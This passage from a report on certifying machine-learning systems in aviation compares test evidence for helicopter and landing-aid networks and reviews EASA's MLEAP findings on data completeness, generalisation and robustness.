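| Weight estimator | 2,110 recordings from helicopters in service | No target proportions in the requirements | Out-of-range values, for the rescaling code only | Largest error; response to sensor faults |
| Sign reader, level D | 150 simulated pictures, about 50 real ones | Random share of the simulated pictures | Low light, poor visibility, text that isn't a sign | Miss rate on real signs |
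| Sign reader, level C | Simulated pictures | Lists of values, without proportions | No separate set | Performance on real signs; how often both networks fail together |
| Landing aid | Validation pictures in place of a test set; 18 approaches | Left for a full development project | Dusk and sharp turns in flight; false detections on the ground | Performance on new runways; rejection of unsuitable inputs in flight |

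Only the first sign reader had an off-nominal test set with its own numerical pass criterion. Most of the off-nominal inputs in the table were easy to get. A simulator can darken a scene, and any evening flight provides dusk conditions. The column includes no hostile inputs and no sensor faults that produce plausible values. A hazard analysis of the weight estimator would rank such faults near the top, because nothing else on board measures the weight.

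The lack of target proportions also affects the nominal results, because the mean error of 1.9% and the detection rate above 99% are averages over mixes of conditions that nobody specified in advance. The helicopter data come from real operations, so their mix may be close to what the same fleet will encounter, whereas a simulator's mix depends on what its operators chose.

### Would better methods have closed the gaps?

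EASA's MLEAP project spent two years trying out methods for checking data, generalisation and robustness. The MLEAP Consortium applied them to three aviation tasks:

| Task | Target |
|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, in several accents | At most 10% of words wrong |
| Finding dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft | 95% accuracy |
| Replacing the lookup tables of a drone collision-avoidance system | Complete agreement with the tables |

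The first two targets, like the helicopter's mean error, can hide serious errors. A transcript that turns "left" into "right" has only one wrong word. The consortium itself asks how the errors are distributed when a model is 95% accurate. If most of them involve small lightning burns, the system may be useless for the inspections where it is needed most.

The consortium identified more than 15 factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative enough. None of the methods it tested could isolate any of these factors. The methods gave useful results for tables of numbers and images, but not for speech. The consortium recommends using the ODD to specify the data beforehand and the trained model's errors to find what is still missing. The landing-aid team did much the same when its validation errors showed that its dataset needed more runways.

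Some theoretical bounds on generalisation were precise enough to support the test results for moderately sized networks, but not for deep ones. The consortium also tried two ways to make up for unbalanced training data in the collision-avoidance task, but neither clearly improved generalisation.

For robustness, the consortium recommends combining statistical tests, formal methods and practical trials. Practical trials give less confidence than the other two, so the consortium would consider them for less critical uses.

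Better methods would have helped the weight estimator most, because its network is small and its inputs are numbers with known ranges. The evidence missing for the two camera systems was mainly real pictures of new places and bad conditions, which no analysis of the existing data could have supplied.

### The first approvals

Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA might first approve systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection systems. This order makes sense for testing if the overrun system works from a few measurements such as speed, height and distance. Its developers could then cover far more of the ODD than the developers of a traffic detector, which has to find small aircraft against every kind of sky and ground.
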